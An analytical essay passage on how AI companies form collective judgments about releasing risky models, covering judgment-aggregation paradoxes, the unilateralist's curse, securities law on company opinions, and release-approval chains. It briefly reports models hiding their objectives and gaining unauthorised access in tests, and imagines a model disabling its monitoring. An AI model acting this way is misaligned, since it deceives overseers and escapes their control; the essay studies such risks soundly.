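List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any procedure that takes each member's set of yes-or-no judgments and produces one set for the group. The group has at least two members, and the propositions before it include two independent ones, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They ask for a collective set that is complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the group accepts any proposition before it that follows from those it has accepted). They assume that each member's own judgments already meet these standards. The procedure must also satisfy three conditions:

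1. Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
2. Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments.
3. Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no procedure satisfies all three conditions and always produces a complete, consistent and deductively closed set.

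Tarn's vote is enough to prove this for three voters. Let P be "the model is dangerously capable" and Q be "the safeguards fall short". P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each, so anonymity and systematicity require Tarn to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has not accepted. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority, or only one supporter, fails in the same way. List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd-sized groups by adding pairs of members with opposite views. For even-sized groups, they use a case where "P and Q" and its negation have equal support.

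So a company that wants coherent judgments has to give something up. It could give up universal domain by trying to prevent the combinations of opinion that lead to incoherent judgments. Suppose the committee had doubted the danger but also trusted the safeguards. The voters would then form a line from the safety team through the executives to the committee, with everyone who says yes to a given question at one end. When an odd number of voters line up like this, the majority's views always match those of the middle voter. Here that is the executives, so Tarn would find the model dangerous but well guarded and release it. Discussion or hiring people who think alike might produce such a line, but neither is certain to work. Hiring for agreement would also lose the independent opinions that the company wanted from having several judges.

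Giving up anonymity means giving someone's judgments special weight. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly let their directors do this, with a shareholder revolt as the remedy if they do it badly. Tarn could limit the power by letting its chief executive step in only when the votes conflict. Its judgment would then be one person's in exactly the cases where its people disagree in this way. (A later section covers who holds such powers at real companies.)

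Tarn could give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and letting its policy determine the conclusion. This works if people agree on what the premises are. But an executive who is sure that release is right may reason backwards and conclude that the safeguards must be good enough. Voters can also misreport their views. The executives, who want a release, can get one by answering no to the first question, which reverses the majority on it. The committee could do the same with the second question.

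If Tarn gives up completeness, it can leave questions open. With k propositions to settle, counting each with its negation as one, a group never contradicts itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Tarn has three propositions, so it needs more than two thirds, which among three voters means all of them. The voters don't all agree on any of the three, so Tarn has no view on the danger, the safeguards or the release. It must still either release the model or not, so the outcome depends on its default. If Tarn releases models unless it finds a reason to stop, it will release this one, but if it requires a positive finding of safety, it won't.

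Tarn could also tolerate the contradiction, or refuse to draw the conclusion that follows from its findings. List and Pettit reject both options because the resulting views could hardly guide action. A large company might still do one of these by accident, if one department filed the findings and another approved the release.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Of these escapes, voting on premises is the easiest to write into a policy, and some evidence suggests it is also more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, assume that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about each premise, and that all their errors are independent. Suppose this chance is 75% for each of Tarn's three voters, and the model really is dangerous and poorly guarded. A majority is right about any one premise 84% of the time, so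 if Tarn votes on premises, it has a 71% chance of being right about both and holding the model back. A single voter is right about both premises only 56% of the time, so if Tarn votes on the conclusion, it has a 59% chance of holding the model back.

However, voting on premises causes more false alarms. If the model is dangerous but well guarded, Tarn wrongly holds it back 13% of the time when it votes on premises and 9% when it votes on the conclusion. Alabert and Farré proved that premise voting is better for every odd committee size and every level of competence above one half, provided both kinds of error matter equally. If releasing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a harmless one, Tarn has even more reason to vote on premises. If delaying a harmless model is worse, which method is better depends on the numbers.

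Making the committee larger can make its decision worse. If each voter is right about each premise 65% of the time, each has a 42% chance of being right about both. Adding such voters makes Tarn more likely to release a dangerous, poorly guarded model if they vote on the conclusion, but more likely to stop it if they vote on the premises. Larger committees have this harmful effect on conclusion votes when each voter's accuracy on each premise is below √0.5, or about 71%, a threshold Alabert and Farré take from earlier work by List.

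It is harder to say how often the two procedures disagree. With three voters and 75% competence, they disagree in 12% of votes on a dangerous, poorly guarded model. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, allow voters' underlying opinions to be related in any way, with independent noise added. They found that as the number of voters, n, grows, the worst-case chance of a paradox is zero, shrinks exponentially or in proportion to 1/√n, or does not shrink at all. This result is more useful for an electorate than for a panel of three. They also note that there is little data, because groups that decide this way tend to do so rarely and in private.

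Premise voting is not always the cautious choice either. Suppose Tarn's policy instead said to release a model only if testing is complete and the safeguards are adequate, and the votes fell in the same pattern. Premise voting would then release a model that two of the three voters wanted to hold back. Whoever drafts the policy can therefore influence later decisions without voting on them.

### The unilateralist's curse

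Several companies may be able to release models with the same dangerous ability, and one release may be enough to do the harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. When any one of several actors can take an action alone, the one who most overrates it tends to take it. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

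In their model, N actors all want what is best for everyone, and each decides whether to take an action. The action's true value, V, is the same whoever takes it. Each actor makes one estimate of V, with a random error independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each actor has a probability p of mistakenly acting, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

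Suppose five companies each estimate the value of a release whose true value is −1, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company releases the model only if its error is above +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The probability that all five hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so the probability that at least one releases it is 58%, even though none of them is greedy or biased. The average of the five estimates would probably be negative, but whether the model is released depends on the highest one. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

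Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They could hold a majority vote among everyone able to act, or each could act only if their estimate exceeded a higher threshold. If true values also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If all five companies used a threshold of 1, the chance of the bad release would fall from 58% to 11%. Each company would then release a model with a true value of +1 only half the time, but the chance that at least one released it would still be 97%.

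One objection is that society already has defences against the curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

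Another objection is that a rule against acting alone might have blocked a good deal of progress in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede the point, and the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped. For catastrophic risk, the historical record is a weak guide anyway because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

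### Companies with several judges

Treating each company as one judge leaves out everyone who might have disagreed with its decision. Suppose instead that each of the five companies has three judges, and that all fifteen make independent errors of the same size as before. The decision rule determines the probability r that a company releases the bad model, and the chance that at least one of the five releases it is 1 − (1 − r)⁵.

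With p still about 16%, a majority of three approves the bad model with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 6.8%. If the company averages the three estimates, the standard deviation of its error falls from 1 to 1/√3, or 0.58, and it releases the bad model 4.2% of the time. If any one judge can release the model, r is 1 − (1 − p)³, or 40%. If every judge has a veto, r is p³, or 0.4%.

| Rule inside each company | One company releases a bad model (−1) | At least one of five releases it | One company releases a good model (+1) |
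|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| Majority of three | 7% | 30% | 93% |
| Average of three | 4% | 19% | 96% |
| Any one of three can release | 40% | 93% | 99.6% |
| Each of three can veto | 0.4% | 2% | 60% |

Majority voting and averaging reduce both kinds of mistake, because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging does better because it takes account of how strongly people feel. If two judges put the value at +0.2 and +0.3 and the third puts it at −2, the majority releases the model while the average of −0.5 stops it. But averaging also rewards exaggeration. The third judge could block almost anything by reporting −10, while in a majority vote an extreme estimate counts no more than a mild one. (Outsiders can combine several people's probabilities too, as a later section explains.)

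When any one judge can release the model, the curse applies within each company as well as between companies, and the five companies behave like fifteen separate actors. A company could end up in this position without choosing it, for example if several employees could each copy and publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

Decades earlier, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985) compared organisations where any one member can approve a project with organisations where every member must agree. The first kind accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. They also studied a combination of the two, which they thought roughly resembled a market economy. A project needs approval from only one of m units, but all n reviewers in that unit must agree. If each reviewer approves with probability p, the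 project's chance of approval is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ, which gives the 2% in the table when m = 5 and n = 3.

The best rule depends on how common bad models are and how much harm they do. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed committees that approve a project when at least k of n members vote for it. They found that majority rule is optimal when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and when projects approved without screening would break even on average. If bad projects are more common or more costly than that, a committee whose members make the two errors equally often should, if anything, require more votes for approval.

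Of our two invented colleagues, Ana would accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe and Ben at most 1%. Suppose half the models under review are bad, meaning they would lead to catastrophe, and each of three judges approves 84% of the good models and 16% of the bad ones. After a vote of two to one in favour, the chance that the model is bad is 16%, because one yes and one no cancel out and leave the evidence of a single yes. That is too high even for Ana. After a unanimous vote in favour the chance is 0.7%, so both would approve, and both should want every judge to have a veto. But if only one model in a thousand were bad, a model that lost by two votes to one would still have just a 0.5% chance of being bad, and even Ben would release it.

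### What a veto costs

The veto almost removes the curse, but it creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member can block an action, the most pessimistic one decides, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. If the true value is +1, giving three members a veto reduces one company's chance of releasing the model from 84% to 60%. With five members the chance would be 42%, and with ten, 18%.

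When a veto blocks a good model, the public may lose much less than the company does. If all five companies give three judges a veto, the chance that at least one releases the good model is still 99%. So if the companies' models are interchangeable, most of the loss from caution is business that goes to a competitor. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid vetoes, even where everyone would be safer if all the companies had them.

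Adding judges also reduces risk much more when every company does it than when only one does. If one of the five companies gives its judges a veto and the other four keep a single judge each, the chance of the bad release falls only from 58% to 50%, almost exactly as it would if the cautious company left the industry.

All these figures assume that people judge the same way under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz made the same simplification in their work on committees, though they acknowledged that an organisation's structure can affect its members' errors. A judge who knows that two colleagues also have a veto may read the test results less carefully, or approve a model she doubts because she is sure someone else will object. If all three reason like this, the 2% is far too low. The figures also assume that everyone is estimating the value to the world, and adding judges who estimate the value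 to the company instead will not help.

### Errors that judges share

The benefit of extra judges depends mostly on their errors being independent, which is unlikely inside one company. The judges read the same test reports, hear the same arguments and may own the same shares. If three judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaging lowers the chance of the bad release only to 44%, compared with 19% if their errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would leave the chance at 34%, which is worse than with three independent judges.

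When everyone on a panel relies on the same evidence, adding members can make the majority more accurate only up to a limit. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But jurors see the facts of a case only through the evidence presented in court. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that the chance of a correct majority verdict then approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If there is a 10% chance that a company's safety tests give a misleading picture, a very large panel reading the results will still be wrong about 10% of the time.

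Asking AI models to be extra judges may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If three judges' errors about a release were as closely correlated, averaging their judgments would lower the chance of the bad release from 58% with one judge to 53%. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with a similar design tended to make more similar errors.

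A shared bias is worse than correlated errors. If a company's culture adds more than 1 to everyone's estimate, a model with a true value of −1 looks good on average, and averaging in more insiders' estimates makes its release more likely. An outside reviewer with a larger random error but no such bias could improve the decision more than several additional insiders.

Companies can also share errors across the industry, since they hire one another's staff and use many of the same tests. Shared errors make the curse less frequent, because there are fewer independent chances for someone to be too optimistic. If all five companies always made the same error, the chance of the bad release would be 16% instead of 58%. But when it did happen, all five would release together, leaving no cautious company to show that the others had made a mistake.

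### What "the company's judgment" means

Bostrom and colleagues' model needs one estimate for each company. When a company has several judges, its decision rule has to produce that estimate from theirs. With three judges, the result is the middle estimate under majority rule, the average if the company averages them, the highest if any one judge can release, and the lowest if every judge has a veto. The average may differ from what anyone in the company believes.

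This number can also be biased when none of the judges is. The highest of three estimates is, on average, 0.85 above the true value, and the lowest is 0.85 below it. So if two companies had equally good judges with the same evidence, but one let any judge release a model and the other let any judge stop it, the first would look reckless from outside and the second timid. That difference would not show that their staff saw the danger differently.

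The deciding judgment can therefore belong to a different person each time, such as whichever judge is in the middle or most worried. Tarn's vote shows that the rule must also specify which question people are voting on and what happens if they leave it undecided. A release is hard for an outsider to interpret without knowing these details. It means that every judge approved if each has a veto, but only that at least one did if any judge can release the model.

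## Official statements and what the law takes a company to know

In US law, whether an employee speaks for a company depends on her authority. She has actual authority if speaking on the subject is part of the job the company gave her, as it is for a press officer or a chief executive. She has apparent authority if the company's own conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that she speaks for it. A company that regularly sends its head of alignment to brief journalists could give her apparent authority on alignment. An employee who posts on X on her own initiative probably has neither.

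When Samuel Marks opened his post by saying that he wrote in a personal capacity, he was telling readers not to assume that he had any such authority. The phrase protects his employer from seeming to hold his views and him from the complaint that he spoke out of turn. But it does not keep his words out of court, because under the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone suing a company can use an employee's statement against it if the statement concerned his work and he made it while employed there. So in a lawsuit about alignment, a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science might be evidence against Anthropic, though the company could dispute it like any other evidence.

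Readers often miss the difference between an employee's view and the company's. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described Evan Hubinger's post as a warning that "his company believes" AI could kill everyone within a decade. Hubinger had given the ten-year estimate only as his own, but the article attributed it to Anthropic.

Chief executives can hardly speak in a personal capacity. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included top executives of three leading AI companies, among them Dario Amodei, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They signed as individuals, but few readers would suppose that a chief executive's personal view of extinction risk differs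 from the one he holds on behalf of his company.

A company's most formal statement is the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public. US law requires the company, its chief executive, its senior finance officers and a majority of its directors to sign it, but does not require any safety researcher to do so.

### What Anthropic tells different audiences

Anthropic's leaders have described the danger differently to different audiences. Amodei published a 38-page essay for general readers in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quoted his view that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it, and noted that he also disliked AI "doomerism". When he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he concentrated on a risk legislators could act on, telling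 them that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. When journalists asked about Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic compared itself with the rest of the industry. City AM reported that the company also pointed to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic's safety reports are narrower. In an October 2025 pilot report, its staff judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its models then in use, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. This judgment is close to a credence, though expressed in words. It does not conflict with Amodei's 10 to 25%, because his figure also covers systems that do not exist yet.

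Securities law restricts what a company can say to investors before an offering. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The announcement followed Rule 135, which allows a short notice of a planned offering, and didn't mention AI risk. That omission is not evidence of what anyone at the company thought, and Amodei gave Bloomberg his estimate the same month. By November he was addressing investors in a promotional video, where he said that humanity could create "an age of miracles" if Anthropic did its work well, and that it had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

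Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the campaigner Max Tegmark's charge that AI leaders warn in public about systems that improve themselves, but boast to investors in private that such work is their "competitive advantage". But work can be both dangerous and profitable, and Anthropic's prospectus was public.

The statements about slowing down are harder to reconcile. As he rang Nasdaq's opening bell on 19 November, Amodei said Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" in the safety of its systems. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. If he read it correctly, Amodei's promise at the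 bell left out a condition that was in the filing.

### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, contains the prospectus, which describes the company and its shares to buyers. The sentence that drew the most attention is in the section on risk factors, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed it in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and goes on to list regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. Their concern is that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people fail to develop, deploy and operate them with "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". According to the filing, the danger is greatest if someone misuses, copies or weaponises the systems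 or gives them a high degree of autonomy.

This sentence gives no probability and does not attribute a belief to Anthropic as a whole. "Within our organization" would be accurate whether one junior researcher or all seven founders had raised the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, set the phrase beside Amodei's own estimate. Someone who read only the prospectus sentence would not learn that the chief executive shared the concern.

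Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic states more directly that "there is a risk" of increasingly autonomous systems taking harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and it calls its own safeguards "incomplete". Nolan also quotes a warning that its models are getting better at defeating some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage well outside the risk factors in which Anthropic adds that misaligned systems could cause large-scale harm through actions their users cannot see or understand.

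Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, still thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

One answer is that a risk factor warns of what could happen, and the company does not have to estimate how likely it is. In a securities-law blog post, *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*, Ervine (2026) wrote that risk factors are meant to describe what makes an investment risky and protect the company against lawsuits. An investor who bought shares after reading about a danger will find it hard to sue over it later, so lawyers list many dangers, both likely and unlikely. Anthropic's sentence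 was unusually frank compared with the earlier filings by other companies that Ervine searched, which mentioned AI's effects on society mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. The length of the warnings proves little, because many of Anthropic's pages concern computing power, customers, regulation and other ordinary business problems.

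The purpose of a risk factor explains why Anthropic gave no probability, so Mowshowitz's criticism is weak if it depends on the missing number. But that purpose does not explain why Anthropic left out who is worried. Anthropic wrote "we believe" when it predicted that AI would transform every sector of the economy and when it said that AI companies must invest in safety. For extinction it wrote "concerns have been raised". A risk factor could have included the fact that Anthropic's chief executive and several of its senior researchers held those concerns.

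Hubinger's post may also help explain the phrase "within our organization". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported on 29 September, three weeks after the post, that Anthropic planned to include the warning. The State of AI, a news site, had pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, a serving head of alignment science would be publicly contradicting its filing. By then, a sentence that attributed the concern only to outsiders would have looked incomplete, so the lawyers had a reason to add the phrase regardless of how many employees shared the concern.

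### When an opinion is untrue or misleading

The law becomes more demanding when a company states an opinion of its own. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). It concerns section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who bought shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or was misleading because it left one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it set the share price, so a court would judge its contents as of that day.

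Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers and others complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought its shares then also sued, but said expressly that they were not alleging dishonesty.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, first explained that an honest opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact by turning out to be wrong. She imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, a month after a competitor brought out one with a higher resolution. Her claim is untrue even if she had not heard about the new product. But if she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is true, because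 she asserted only her belief.

Saying "I believe" does not fully protect a speaker, though. If the executive knows that her televisions are second best, she has misstated her own belief. If she says she believes they are the best because they use a patented technology, she also asserts that they use it, which may be false. The pension funds could use neither argument, because they accepted that Omnicare was sincere and its sentences contained no such supporting facts.

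Kagan also wrote that a sincere opinion can mislead through what it omits. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a registration statement will assume that the company made some serious inquiry, and she expects the opinion to fit the information the company had at the time. The sentence could therefore mislead her if the company never consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers advised the opposite, or if it knew that the government disagreed.

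Yet the company need not disclose every fact that points the other way. In Kagan's example, a junior attorney doubts that a practice is legal, but six colleagues senior to him approve it. The company can leave out his doubts without misleading anyone, even if he later proves right, because investors understand that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. Whether an omission misleads also depends on context, because readers take account of hedges and warnings elsewhere in the document and assume that more research lies behind a specific claim than behind a vague one.

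An investor who sues must therefore identify a particular fact about what the company investigated or knew, and show that leaving it out made the opinion misleading. The pension funds alleged one such fact, a lawyer's warning to Omnicare that a certain contract carried a heightened legal risk. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider that warning, along with the lawyer's status and expertise and the other legal information Omnicare had.

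Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought this test too broad. He argued that people consult experts partly because experts know how much investigation a question needs. An expert who gives an opinion, in his view, implies only that he holds it, that he considers his basis for it sufficient and that he is not certain. Scalia predicted that investors who lost money on an honest mistake would argue that the investigation had been inadequate. Kagan replied that a company can avoid the problem by disclosing the basis of its opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

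### Three kinds of dissent

Suppose that Tarn, the invented AI company, is about to sell shares and writes in its registration statement, "We believe there is very little risk that our current model will cause a catastrophe." Its eight executives sincerely think the chance is below 1 in 1,000. A buyer could hardly argue that the sentence is untrue, so she would have to argue that Tarn misled her by omitting what its safety researchers thought.

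First, suppose one junior researcher puts the chance at 1 in 50 and the other 59 agree with the executives. This is almost exactly Kagan's example, and Tarn can leave out the researcher's estimate. That could change if he had evidence the others lacked. If he alone had watched the model disable its monitoring, the important omission would be the test result, which matters however junior he is.

Now suppose the dissenter is the head of alignment. Kagan's instruction to consider status and expertise favours disclosure, since many investors would assume that the person in charge of alignment agreed with the company's opinion about it. But Tarn could answer that it heard her arguments and that 59 qualified people rejected them. The case could go either way. Tarn's position would be stronger if she had already made her estimate public, because investors who knew about the omission when they bought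 cannot recover under section 11.

If all 60 researchers dissent, Tarn is like a company that calls its conduct lawful against its lawyers' advice. The executives may have their reasons, such as a favourable report from outside evaluators, but an investor would not expect the company's own experts all to disagree. Tarn has probably misled her under Kagan's test, but might not have under Scalia's, provided the executives honestly thought they had a sufficient basis for their statement. Tarn could protect itself by disclosing the disagreement and answering it, which Hormio's test would also require.

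In all three cases the disagreement is about how high the chance is. If the researchers agreed with the executives that it was 1 in 2,000 but thought even that too high to accept, Tarn's sentence would still fairly describe the evidence. Readers could not tell from the word "little" that the two groups disagreed about how much risk to accept, and Kagan's test would probably not cover that disagreement.

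The test also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. "Below 1 in 1,000" implies more research than "very little risk", so it is easier to challenge. Kagan doubted that liability would keep useful opinions out of filings, because favourable opinions help companies sell shares. That reasoning does not apply to an estimate as alarming as Amodei's, which a company has no commercial reason to include. The safest way to leave it out is to state no opinion at all.

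Anthropic's sentence about existential risk is of this kind. It doesn't claim that the risk is low, and it mentions internal concern, so a buyer suing on the Omnicare model would have little to challenge. She might argue that "concerns have been raised" is a half-truth if most senior staff share those concerns. But newspapers had published Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates before the sale, and Anthropic would respond that she already knew about them.

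Section 11 protects only people who buy shares, and only against losing money on them. Ervine asked who could sue if AI caused human extinction. SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements to anyone, not just investors, about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

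### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Kagan wrote of information "in the issuer's possession", where the issuer is the company that sells the shares. She did not say whether a company possesses information that only one employee knows, or that is in a memo no executive has read. Courts decide that using rules they developed mostly outside securities law.

The oldest is imputation. The general American law of agency treats a company as knowing whatever an employee knows if the fact is material to her duties. If a tester at Tarn sees the model disable its monitoring, the law treats Tarn as knowing it too, even if she tells nobody. A cook's knowledge of the same fact, overheard in the canteen, would not count as Tarn's because it isn't material to the cook's duties. The rule has exceptions for an employee who is acting against the company, such as an embezzler, and for one who owes somebody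 else a duty to keep the fact secret. It prevents companies from benefiting when information fails to reach the top, and gives them a reason to make sure it does.

Imputation is less straightforward for risk judgments than for facts. If a researcher at Tarn puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 50, Tarn knows that one of its experts made this estimate and what evidence she had for it. It does not know that the chance is 1 in 50, because she does not know that either. Knowing about her estimate and evidence may still be enough to make an opposite opinion in Tarn's prospectus misleading.

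Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. Suppose a tester knows that Tarn's model can switch off a particular monitor, an engineer knows that a product for hospitals relies on that monitor alone, and a salesperson knows that a hospital has started using the product. None of them knows the other two facts. Imputation attributes each fact to Tarn separately. The collective knowledge doctrine lets a court combine the facts and treat Tarn as knowing all three.

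The standard authority on what a company knows is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court in Boston decided in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions, this bank failed to report a customer who withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide their work, and the knowledge needed for it, into small pieces, so a company's knowledge of an operation has to be the total of those pieces.

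Even in that case, the doctrine had a limit. The bank was guilty only if it had broken the law wilfully, and the jury could not find wilfulness just by adding up what innocent employees knew. The judge told jurors to look for an employee who had acted wilfully, or for flagrant indifference to the rules by the bank as an institution. Later courts have been wary of going further. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a government contractor was accused of hiding conflicts of interest. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could not prove the contractor's guilty knowledge by combining information held by different employees, none of whom knew that the claims were false.

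Adding up knowledge also overlooks the difference between having three facts and drawing the conclusion that follows from them. Nobody at Tarn has concluded that a hospital is relying on a monitor the model can switch off. If a court says Tarn knew the hospital was in danger, it in effect means that Tarn ought to have put the facts together. That may be a good reason to hold Tarn responsible, but an outsider can't learn from it what anyone there believed.

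The main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers misleading statements that a company makes in connection with trading in its shares. These can include statements in interviews and blog posts. The rule matters more to Anthropic now that the public can trade its stock. An investor suing under it must prove scienter, an intention to deceive, rather than knowledge alone, though most appeals courts also accept recklessness. When the defendant is a company, judges therefore have to decide whose state of mind to examine.

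In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the appeals court in New Orleans considered what was known by the officials who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it, and refused to use the collective knowledge of everyone at the company. In a separate lawsuit against Omnicare in 2014, the appeals court in Cincinnati used a somewhat longer list that included people who prepared or reviewed the statement, and senior managers or directors who tolerated it afterwards. The appeals court in Chicago allows an investor to proceed without naming anyone if the falsehood is large enough. Judge Richard Posner explained in 2008 that if General Motors announced it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, someone senior enough to know that was false must have approved the announcement.

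These rules could produce odd results at an AI company. Suppose Tarn's executives sincerely tell the public that the risk is very low, and nobody has told them that all 60 researchers disagree. Tarn has probably not committed fraud, even though the law imputes knowledge of the disagreement to it. But if the head of alignment, one of the 60, helped to draft the statement while believing it false, the Cincinnati court could treat her state of mind as Tarn's, which might give the company the guilty mind that fraud requires.

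### What people mean by "the company knew"

In ordinary speech, "the company knew" usually means that people with the power to act knew and carried on anyway, which is why it sounds like an accusation. In Lackey's version of Philip Morris, all the directors knew that smoking caused cancer, so the company knew in this sense, and it would also count as knowing under almost any legal test.

In Tarn's case, the legal and ordinary meanings differ. If a court found that Tarn knew its model could disable a monitor, on the grounds that one tester had seen it happen, "Tarn knew" would be a fair summary of the ruling, but most newspaper readers would take it to mean that the executives had known, which might be false. Readers could just as easily make the opposite mistake if a judge dismissed a fraud claim because no executive had meant to deceive investors, and Tarn announced that the court had cleared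 it, even though every member of its safety team had thought the risk was high.

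## Who can approve or stop a release

Before an AI company releases a model, some of its staff test the model, others recommend what to do, and somebody decides. The leading developers describe these steps in safety frameworks, public documents that set out how a company will handle models that could cause severe harm. The companies write these documents themselves and revise them often, so a description of one is accurate only as of its date. The people who decide on a release also answer to a board of directors, which is chosen by somebody else.

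### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It covers abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. Under the revised version, a model with a "High" level of such an ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" level needs them while it is still in development.

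Staff write reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees from across the company, receives the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

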